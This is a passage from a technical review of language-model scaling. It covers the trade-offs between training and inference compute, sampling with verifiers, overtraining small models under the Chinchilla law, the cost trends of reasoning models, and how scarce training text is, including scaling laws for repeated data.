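Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models in his comparison by half-year of release and found that even these gains levelled off in every period. The run with the most tokens usually did not score highest. The number of tokens that gave the best score has generally risen over time, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

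This evidence is weaker than an experiment on one model because each point on his curves averages the ten best models in a range of token counts. A curve can flatten partly because different models fall in different ranges. His data also exclude repeated sampling, which could extend the gains on tasks that software can check.

Some abilities require training that inference compute cannot replace. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluation organisation METR uses. There is therefore no exchange rate between training and inference compute for these tasks.

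### When sampling beats more training data

Experiments on language models change many things at once, which makes it hard to tell why sampling works in one case and fails in another. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a system simple enough to solve with equations. The system learns a linear rule from n noisy examples. For a new question, its possible answers form a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s, and the true answer is μ. The system draws k answers from this curve, and a scorer rates each one by how far it is from the scorer's own estimate of the true answer.

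If the scorer's estimate is exactly right and the system always keeps the top-rated answer, the expected squared error for large k is

error ≈ (π s² / k²) × exp(Δ² / s²)

where Δ = m − μ is the distance between the centre of the curve and the truth. The 1/k² arises because the answers near the truth lie closer together as k grows. With twice as many draws, the nearest one is on average half as far away, which cuts the squared error to a quarter.

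The exponential factor penalises a model that is confidently wrong. When the centre of the curve is one, two or three standard deviations from the truth, the factor is 2.7, 55 or about 8,100, and the system needs 1.6, 7.4 or 90 times as many samples to compensate. At six standard deviations it would need about 66 million times as many. Extra samples easily correct random scatter around a nearly right answer, but using them to correct a systematic mistake takes a lot of computation.

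More training data instead moves the centre of the curve toward the truth. With an ideal scorer and strict selection, taking 1% more samples always reduces the error by about 2%. When the system already has ample data, the centre is nearly right and adding 1% more examples reduces the error by far less, so sampling is the better use of extra computation. Halder and Pehlevan model a harder task as one with noisier training examples. As the noise rises, extra data becomes more valuable and the advantage of sampling shrinks.

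If the scorer is bad, then with enough samples the system will find an answer almost exactly where the scorer's estimate lies, so the final error becomes the scorer's own error. Before that point, the error can fall and then rise again, in which case an intermediate number of samples is best. Softer selection, in which the system picks at random but favours high scores, limits the damage from a bad scorer but wastes some of the value of a good one. If selection is soft enough, more data can help more than more samples, even when the scorer is accurate.

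Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. With a general-purpose language model as a weak judge, the error was lowest at an intermediate number of samples. With a scorer trained to check each step of a mathematical solution, the error kept falling over almost the whole range. They describe the agreement with their equations as qualitative. The two settings differ because an answer close to the truth is nearly as good as the truth in the equations but wrong on a mathematics test.

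### A missing fact and a provable theorem

The limits of sampling are clearest for facts absent from the training text. If no training document mentions a private person, the best a model can do when asked for their birthday is to spread its guesses over the year. If it guesses all 365 days equally often, 1,000 samples have a 94% chance of including the right date, so the model would appear to succeed nearly always when measured by pass@k. But the system has no way to tell which date is right, so the one it returns is correct 0.27% of the time, the same as a single guess. A longer chain of reasoning does not help either, because the date does not follow from anything the model has learned.

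Adding a checker would not make the method work. The system would need a register of birthdays to confirm one, and anyone with that register could look up the date without the model. Systems that search documents while answering can get around missing facts this way, but they do so by adding data at inference.

Now suppose the task is to prove a theorem in Lean, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 99.3%, and Lean can identify it without a reference proof. The wrong attempts waste only compute. The theorem may be absent from the training text too, but its proof follows from definitions and axioms that the model can have learned. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with many attempts per problem proved more of the Lean problems than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one.

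A checker is still not enough if the model almost never produces a correct answer. Brown and colleagues observe that a model which gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem, given unlimited samples. But even with tests to confirm any correct program, the Pythia models produced none in 10,000 attempts at each problem, probably because they had seen little code in training. If the chance of a valid proof were one in a billion, the Lean example would need billions of attempts.

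Many real facts fall between these two cases because they appear once or twice in the model's training data. Suppose the model gives the right birthday 3% of the time and every other date about 0.27% of the time. In 1,000 samples, the right date appears about 30 times and each other date about three times, so a vote would find it. But the right date is also the model's single most probable answer, so the extra samples recover hardly anything that taking that answer would miss.

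Snell and colleagues expected test-time compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it. They chose a mathematics test for that reason, so they assumed this distinction rather than testing it. When training data is scarce, extra inference may make up for some of the missing text that would have improved a model's reasoning, but it cannot replace text that was the only source of a fact.

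### Does the cost stay high?

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but pays for inference with each answer. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the recent gains from reasoning will therefore remain expensive. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer answers, so further progress by this route will keep raising the cost of use by orders of magnitude. Developers can't avoid this by doing more reinforcement learning, because its returns are low by his estimate.

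Epoch AI disputed both parts of the argument in February 2026. Ord's estimate that 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute matches 100 times the inference compute comes mainly from two charts OpenAI published of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The second slope is roughly half as steep, so the same gain would take 100 × 100 times the compute. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. The estimate is also sensitive to rounding, since these scores give about 4,000 instead of 10,000 if the ratio of the slopes isn't rounded to one half. Epoch AI adds that a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope in another study, though that study used far less compute than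 o1.

Its other objection is that the cost of reaching any given level of performance soon falls. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in those eight months, or about five per year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

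Other estimates are higher and less stable. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year. A weighted average of the same trends gives a factor of 32,000 a year, or 27 without the one score threshold where the first reasoning model distorts the trend. Epoch AI suspects that small models do better on benchmarks than in real use, so all these estimates may overstate their abilities. It also expects the decline to slow if there is a size below which models cannot work well as general agents.

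The two sides are partly describing different things, since Ord is concerned with the cost of the newest capability and Epoch AI with the cost of a fixed one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds both patterns in the same price data. The price of a given score fell rapidly, while record scores often came from more expensive models. A user who always needs the best available system can therefore face high bills every year, while a user whose task doesn't change pays less over time.

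Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether the rising cost of running frontier models is a sign of trouble. A model uses more tokens on a ten-hour task than on a one-hour task, just as a person would charge for more hours. On this view, affordability depends on the model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suspects that the cost of AI agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which would raise that fraction.

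The first Redwood post illustrates its argument with invented data, but another Redwood Research post estimates that, on tasks of the length a frontier model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3% of what a human would. This share has not risen as models have improved. Half of those attempts fail, so each success costs about 6% of what a human would, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. That is still far below human cost, and the stable share is evidence against the idea that recent progress has come mainly from spending closer to what a human would cost.

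Prices also depend on the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that demand from AI agents working over long texts may soon exceed supply, which would raise the price of frontier models even as smaller models catch up with today's frontier.

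## Training smaller models for longer

Overtraining a small model until it performs as well as a larger one saves inference compute on every token it processes or generates. But the developer needs more training compute and, above all, much more text.

### The price of a smaller model

The Chinchilla law gives the price. Call the original model's penalty for limited size a and its penalty for limited text b. Dividing the number of parameters by s multiplies a by s^α. To keep the loss the same, b has to fall by as much as a rose, so the number of training tokens has to grow by a factor of

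(b / (a + b − a·s^α))^(1/β)

If a model is s times smaller and trains on k times as much text, its training compute is multiplied by k/s, because each token passes through a smaller model. For a model half the size, the text multiplier is therefore twice the compute multiplier.

With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a is 0.0815 and b is 0.0752 for Chinchilla. Halving the model's size raises a to 0.1037, so b must fall to 0.0530 to keep their sum the same, which takes 2.6 times as much training text. The table repeats this calculation for other sizes, using the fitted law rather than measurements of real models. The last column gives the number of served tokens after which the smaller model has used less total compute than Chinchilla.

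| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, relative to Chinchilla | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Served tokens to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 | – |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 21 | 5.2 | 24 trillion |
| 12 billion | 1,300 trillion | 920 | 160 | 800 trillion |
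| Below 10.7 billion | No amount is enough | – | – | – |

Reducing the model from 70 to 50 billion parameters cuts inference compute by 29% and raises training compute by 6%, because near the optimum a small shift between parameters and text hardly affects the loss. Further reductions require much more text. Going from 70 to 35 billion parameters takes 2.6 times as much, and going from 35 to 17.5 billion takes another eightfold increase. At 12 billion, the size penalty makes up 96% of the total penalty that Chinchilla's loss allows. Below about 10.7 billion, it exceeds that total, so no amount of text can bring the model to Chinchilla's loss.

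Under this law, a developer can't shrink a compute-optimal model of any size by more than a factor of six or seven without losing quality.

These numbers depend heavily on the constants. With the original ones, a quarter-size model would need only 4.8 times the text and 1.2 times the training compute, and the limit would be near 4 billion parameters. The original fit puts Chinchilla's text penalty at 0.142 instead of 0.075, so it leaves almost twice as much loss for extra text to remove. The corrected constants fit the data better, but the formula may be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with one in which size and text interact, as in the earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues. On one large collection of training runs, the interacting formula's error was about a third as large when predicting the loss of models larger than those used for fitting, and less than half as large when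 predicting the loss of longer runs. The exact position of the limit is therefore uncertain, though some limit is very likely.

### Choosing the size from expected use

The break-even column tells a developer when a given small model beats Chinchilla, but not which size is best. Sardana and colleagues solved that problem by fixing the quality and minimising lifetime compute. If S is the number of tokens the model will serve, the penalties at the minimum satisfy

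α·a = β·b·(1 + S/3D)

With no users, S is zero and the condition is the ordinary Chinchilla balance. As S grows, the best model has fewer parameters and more training text, so its size penalty is larger and its text penalty is smaller. With the corrected constants, the 35-billion-parameter model in the table is the best choice for matching Chinchilla's quality at about 9.4 trillion served tokens. The 17.5-billion-parameter model is best only at about 360 trillion, which the imagined service with 300 million daily users would take more than three years to reach.

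Sardana and colleagues found the best model size numerically because no general algebraic solution exists. When a model will get only modest use, the best choice changes little. For example, a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 100 billion tokens should train a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times as much text. For the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28% of lifetime compute.

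Minimising cost instead of FLOPs favours even smaller models, because chips run inefficiently when they generate text. Sardana and colleagues priced training and inference at rental rates for Nvidia's A100 chips. In their example, a model must serve 35 billion requests and match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 4.26 trillion tokens. Minimising compute leads to a model with 41.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.9 trillion tokens. Minimising cost leads to 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion tokens, and reduces the total cost from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.

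Developers probably can't achieve that saving, because Sardana and colleagues used the original Chinchilla constants. Under the corrected constants, the 21.5-billion-parameter model would need about 500 trillion tokens to match the larger model, not 27 trillion. There is still a case for some overtraining, but the best model is larger than their table suggests. Developers also have to estimate demand before training, and if the estimate is wrong, the model will be the wrong size.

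### What happens at extreme ratios

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law mostly to runs with fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so applying it at 1,000 or 10,000 is extrapolation. Sardana and colleagues tested this range by training 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. They trained only the smallest size to 10,000 tokens per parameter. That run used 1.5 trillion tokens, more than Chinchilla was trained on, for a model with less than 1/400 as many parameters. They trained the other sizes to at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion-parameter model only once, at 20.

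Loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on a broad set of tests rose as it fell. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence of a saturation point, or of the "critical model size" that the researcher Harm de Vries had proposed. De Vries put that size at about 30% of the compute-optimal size and argued that no amount of text would let a model below it match the compute-optimal model.

The experiment is weaker evidence against a critical size than it may seem, because a model's loss can fall with every additional token and still approach a limit above the loss of a larger model. The corrected Chinchilla law has such a limit, and it also predicts that a 150-million-parameter model's loss would drop by about 0.02 between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. A direct test of the limit would require training a model well below the critical size and checking whether it ever matched the compute-optimal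 one.

Sardana and colleagues also found that extra training text helped less than the usual fits predict. The formula overestimated the gains from longer training when they fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. No version of the fit described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

Published small models show similarly slow gains. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) compares the average scores of three models of about 135 million parameters on six tests. The model trained on 13 billion tokens scored 41.5%, the one trained on 600 billion scored 47.7%, and the one trained on 2 trillion scored 49.2%. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the number of tokens alone.

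### How far developers go

Most recent open models were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The table draws on Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* and the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), one researcher's compilation of developers' reports. The figures for Llama 3.2 come from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). For mixture-of-experts models, the table gives the number of active parameters, those used to process each token, in brackets.

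| Model | Year | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter (per active parameter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 1.23 billion | Up to 9 trillion | 7,300 |
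| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 22 (400) |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,125 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 16 (484) |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 38 (713) |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025. A mixture-of-experts model also stores what it has learned in its inactive parameters, so neither its tokens per active parameter nor its tokens per total parameter can be compared exactly with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

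Developers do not necessarily choose the highest ratios to save compute at inference. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the same 36 trillion tokens, so the ratio of 60,000 mainly reflects the small size of the smallest model. A developer who already has a large body of text can reuse it for a family of models and needs only the additional training compute. Google instead gave its Gemma 3 models different amounts, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model to 14 trillion for the 27-billion-parameter model.

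Longer training helps the smallest models only a little. Under the corrected scaling law, increasing a 0.6-billion-parameter model's training text from 1 trillion to 36 trillion tokens lowers its loss by about 0.06, while the part of the loss due to the model's small size stays at 0.43.

Parameters seem hardest to replace when a task depends on remembered facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its Flash model, with 13 billion active parameters, scored far below its Pro model, with 49 billion, on knowledge tests, and attributes the gap to the larger model's greater capacity to retain knowledge. Flash came much closer to the best open models on mathematical reasoning and code.

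That gap later narrowed. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a newer model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters matches the older Pro model overall and has comparable world knowledge. DeepSeek credits better selection of training data, among other changes. The newer model therefore mostly shows the effect of improved methods, which give a better model for the same parameters and tokens, rather than the effect of training longer on the same kind of text. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens, also attributes the recent progress of small models to better data as well as longer training.

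### When the model gets several attempts

Sardana and colleagues assume that each question gets one answer. Roberts and colleagues dropped that assumption when they combined overtraining with repeated sampling, in what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They choose three quantities together, the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k, under two separate limits:

6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ inference budget

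The inference budget covers one token position across all k attempts. When both budgets are fully spent, halving N doubles both the training text and the number of attempts, whereas in the Chinchilla problem it doubles only the text. The extra attempts shift the best choice toward smaller models, even for a model that will only ever answer one question, because the calculation does not include total demand.

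#### Two ways to predict success

Roberts and colleagues predicted performance in two ways. Their loss fit adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here the loss is the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over the questions in a test. G and γ are fitted constants like the others, and the last term shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

Their accuracy fit predicts pass@k itself. It uses the Chinchilla formula to predict a model's loss on the test and converts that into an average success rate for single attempts. The average alone would overstate the value of extra attempts, so the fit also estimates how widely the success rates spread. It describes them with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, a and b, that here have nothing to do with the penalties above. The expected result is

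pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that has the effect of averaging over all the success rates. Suppose the average rate is 10% and a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so that most questions are nearly hopeless and a few are nearly certain. Ten attempts then succeed on 26% of questions.

#### The experiment

The 106 models had 5 million to 901 million parameters and were trained on roughly 50 million to 120 billion tokens. Roberts and colleagues took 85 from an earlier study and heavily overtrained 21 new ones. They tested every model on eight tasks. Four were existing tests, including school-level science questions and LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The other four were sets of 1,000 simple completions that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote.

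To check the laws, they fitted the laws to the 85 ordinary models and used them to predict the results of the overtrained ones. The average relative error was 2.8% for the loss fit and 8.4% for the accuracy fit, and both fits predicted somewhat better results than the models achieved. They then compared real models at a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. At that inference budget, a model with 37 million parameters can make about 27 attempts, one with 455 million can make about two, and one with 901 million can make one.

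| Task | Best overtrained model (parameters) | Chinchilla-optimal model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
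| Everyday causes | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The overtrained model did better in every comparison, but it again needed more training text. At the same training budget, a 37-million-parameter model trains on about 115 billion tokens and a 455-million-parameter model on about 9 billion. The LAMBADA comparison is the fairest because its larger model trains on about 21 tokens per parameter. The 901-million-parameter models train on only about 5 tokens per parameter at this budget, which is well below the usual recommendation and makes them weaker baselines.

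#### How far the result carries

All the scores are pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to find the correct attempt. On LAMBADA, checking the 27 guesses would require already knowing the missing word. Without a reliable verifier, the small model loses much of its advantage.

Roberts and colleagues also computed pass@k from the probability that each model assigned to the exact wording of the correct answer, without drawing samples. This takes little compute and is precise, but it gives no credit for correct answers worded differently, which may explain why scores on the science questions are so low. Doubling the result on ARC-Easy means going from 7 questions in 10,000 to 14.

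The forecasts for large models are much less reliable than the results for small ones. Roberts and colleagues extend both fits to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times their largest run. At that scale they recommend extreme overtraining, and the accuracy fit favors more of it than the loss fit does. They assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. Their tests were also too easy to establish whether many attempts by a small model would make up for its size on hard problems. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, which used much larger models, repeated attempts often did not make up for size.

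### Overtrained models can be harder to adapt

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general tests, even though it had been better before fine-tuning.

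The saved versions came from one training run, so they also differed in how far the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, had fallen. To rule out this explanation, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. This noise did more damage to models trained on more text. Longer training also made the models better to begin with, so their performance after the noise was added first rose with training and then fell. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and the decline began earlier when the updates were larger.

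A developer can limit the damage with smaller updates, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues prove that this trade-off exists in a simple two-layer linear network. In real models, how much it matters depends on the scale and the task. They saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model's decline began at about 2,500, so the larger model may not have been trained on enough tokens to show a decline.

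Roberts and colleagues checked whether this fragility cancels the advantage of overtraining. After they fine-tuned their models on three of the science tests, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower than without fine-tuning, but still far above Chinchilla's ratio. With the same inference budget, an overtrained 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8% on SciQ, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model, which had 347 million parameters.

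## How scarce human text is, and how scarcity changes the trade-off

Overtraining saves inference compute only if the developer can find the extra text. People write more text every day, although OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that all human data for AI training "has been exhausted" and the claim of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data". A data bottleneck can still begin long before developers have used all the text. It begins when useful fresh text stops growing in step with compute, so that each increase in compute improves models less than it would have with more text.

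Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year and web text about 3%. Under the 20-to-1 rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text, so if these trends continue, the ratio of text needed to text available nearly doubles every year.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) define what limits training in a way that a developer can test on a model of a given size. Training is compute-bound while more passes over the same text, or paraphrases of it, still lower the loss. It is data-bound when only fresh text would lower the loss, and model-bound when only more parameters would.

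### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; thoroughly revised in 2024). It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. With the uncertainty in each number included, the median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

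They then adjusted the estimate for quality and repetition. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can use only 10–40% of web text without harming the model, which leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues count as multiplying the stock by up to five. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, gives the result as about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes repetition, so developers cannot increase it by repeating the text.

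The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this trend with a projection based on future compute and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. In their median projection, a single training run uses the whole stock of human text in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

Overtraining brings the date forward. With training compute held fixed, five times as many tokens per parameter means √5 times as much text.

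| Tokens per parameter, relative to compute-optimal | Text for the same training compute | Year the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 2028 |
| 5× | 2.2× | 2027 |
| 100× | 10× | 2025 |

These dates could easily change again. The 2022 version of the paper put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that it would run out by 2024. The estimate of the stock later rose thirtyfold, mainly because other researchers found that well-filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, and that repeating text does little harm.

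Later publications have kept the revised range. According to Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*, the *AI Index Report 2026* also cites projections of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says that finding enough data for the largest training runs of 2030 "may be challenging", but that synthetic data and data from other media should make it possible.

Published token counts have not clearly kept to the trend. If the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. Qwen3 matched that in 2025 with 36 trillion, but GLM-5 used only 28.5 trillion in 2026. These two models are weak evidence about the whole field, because many developers of closed models keep their counts secret and the published counts can include repeated or synthetic text. If all of Qwen3's tokens were distinct web text, they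 would be between a sixth and two thirds of the usable stock.

Other sources of human text would not add much time. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps could delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half, but using private messages would violate privacy, and rival companies hold the data. Paying people to write is too expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

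### Repeating the text

A developer who runs short of text can train on what there is more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much a repeated token is worth. They express the result in effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss:

effective tokens = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

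U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, close to the 4 times that all-new text would provide. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and more passes can never raise this above 16 times. In the largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion distinct tokens.

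In this formula, more passes never make the model worse. In practice they can cause overfitting, where the model begins to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their runs, for example at 44 passes, but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable training settings to prevent it.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put overfitting into the law. They count repeated tokens as fresh in the Chinchilla formula and add a separate penalty, which in its simplest form is

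P·R·N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. Among their runs with repeated text, this one-constant version explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. A version with four constants, in which the penalty rises faster than the number of repeats, explained 99%. The table applies that version to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens.

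| Passes | Penalty for limited text | Penalty for overfitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Going from eight passes to sixteen doubles the training compute and makes this model worse. The developer would do better to spend the extra compute on a larger model.

The two groups disagree about how to divide compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend smaller models and more passes over the data, which also reduces inference compute. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes, and tested this with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute. Their own scaling law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the earlier law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model reached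 a lower loss (2.88 versus 2.96) but takes 2.3 times as much compute per token to run.

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the earlier law, which came from DeepMind's training runs. When they refitted the constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the earlier law also predicted that larger models would do better. But Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice, with 25 billion distinct tokens and about 460 times as much compute. Their model reached a lower loss than one sized by the Chinchilla law, with 27% fewer parameters. Refitting the constants cannot change that result, so the best choice for large models is still uncertain.

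The exact form of the penalty is also unsettled. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that modified versions of Lovelace and colleagues' formula better predicted the loss for numbers of passes that weren't used in the fit.

Repetition may also become less useful as models grow. Qin and colleagues fitted a law in which the maximum benefit of repetition depends on model size and tokens per parameter. The law, extrapolated from models of at most 600 million parameters, supports the four-pass rule only for models of about 3 billion parameters with a Chinchilla-style amount of text. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition is worth only about 1.6 times the distinct text, a tenth of the earlier ceiling. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the same constants predict that four passes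 would raise the loss of the 8.7-billion-parameter model above by about 2%, while the measured increase was 0.5%.

### Using more compute on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, both more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the models worse, and the best loss was 3.75.

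The first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step. The best value for large models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues' results help explain this, since increasing weight decay tenfold in their runs cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. The same increase made models worse when they saw their text only once, so stronger weight decay is worth using only when text is scarce.

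Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With unlimited members of unlimited size, the estimated loss is 3.17, and the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The 5.17 estimate relies on one extrapolation based on another. The best ensemble they actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the ordinary method with 3.75 times as much text.

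An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every token. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single new 300-million-parameter model, which they trained on the original text and text the ensemble generated. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained without the ensemble's text. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over that single model, at an eighth of the inference compute.

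They also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed, but they trained the 73-billion-token model with another team's settings. On 4 billion tokens, processing fewer examples per update raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings might also have raised the 73-billion-token model's score, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

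The main experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, while a large model is trained on thousands of times more. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the saving stays about the same with more text, but they warn that the curves are noisy.

### Why a shortage of text makes inference more expensive

Training takes 6ND FLOP and inference takes 2N FLOP per token. Dividing one by the other gives

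inference compute per token = training compute / 3D

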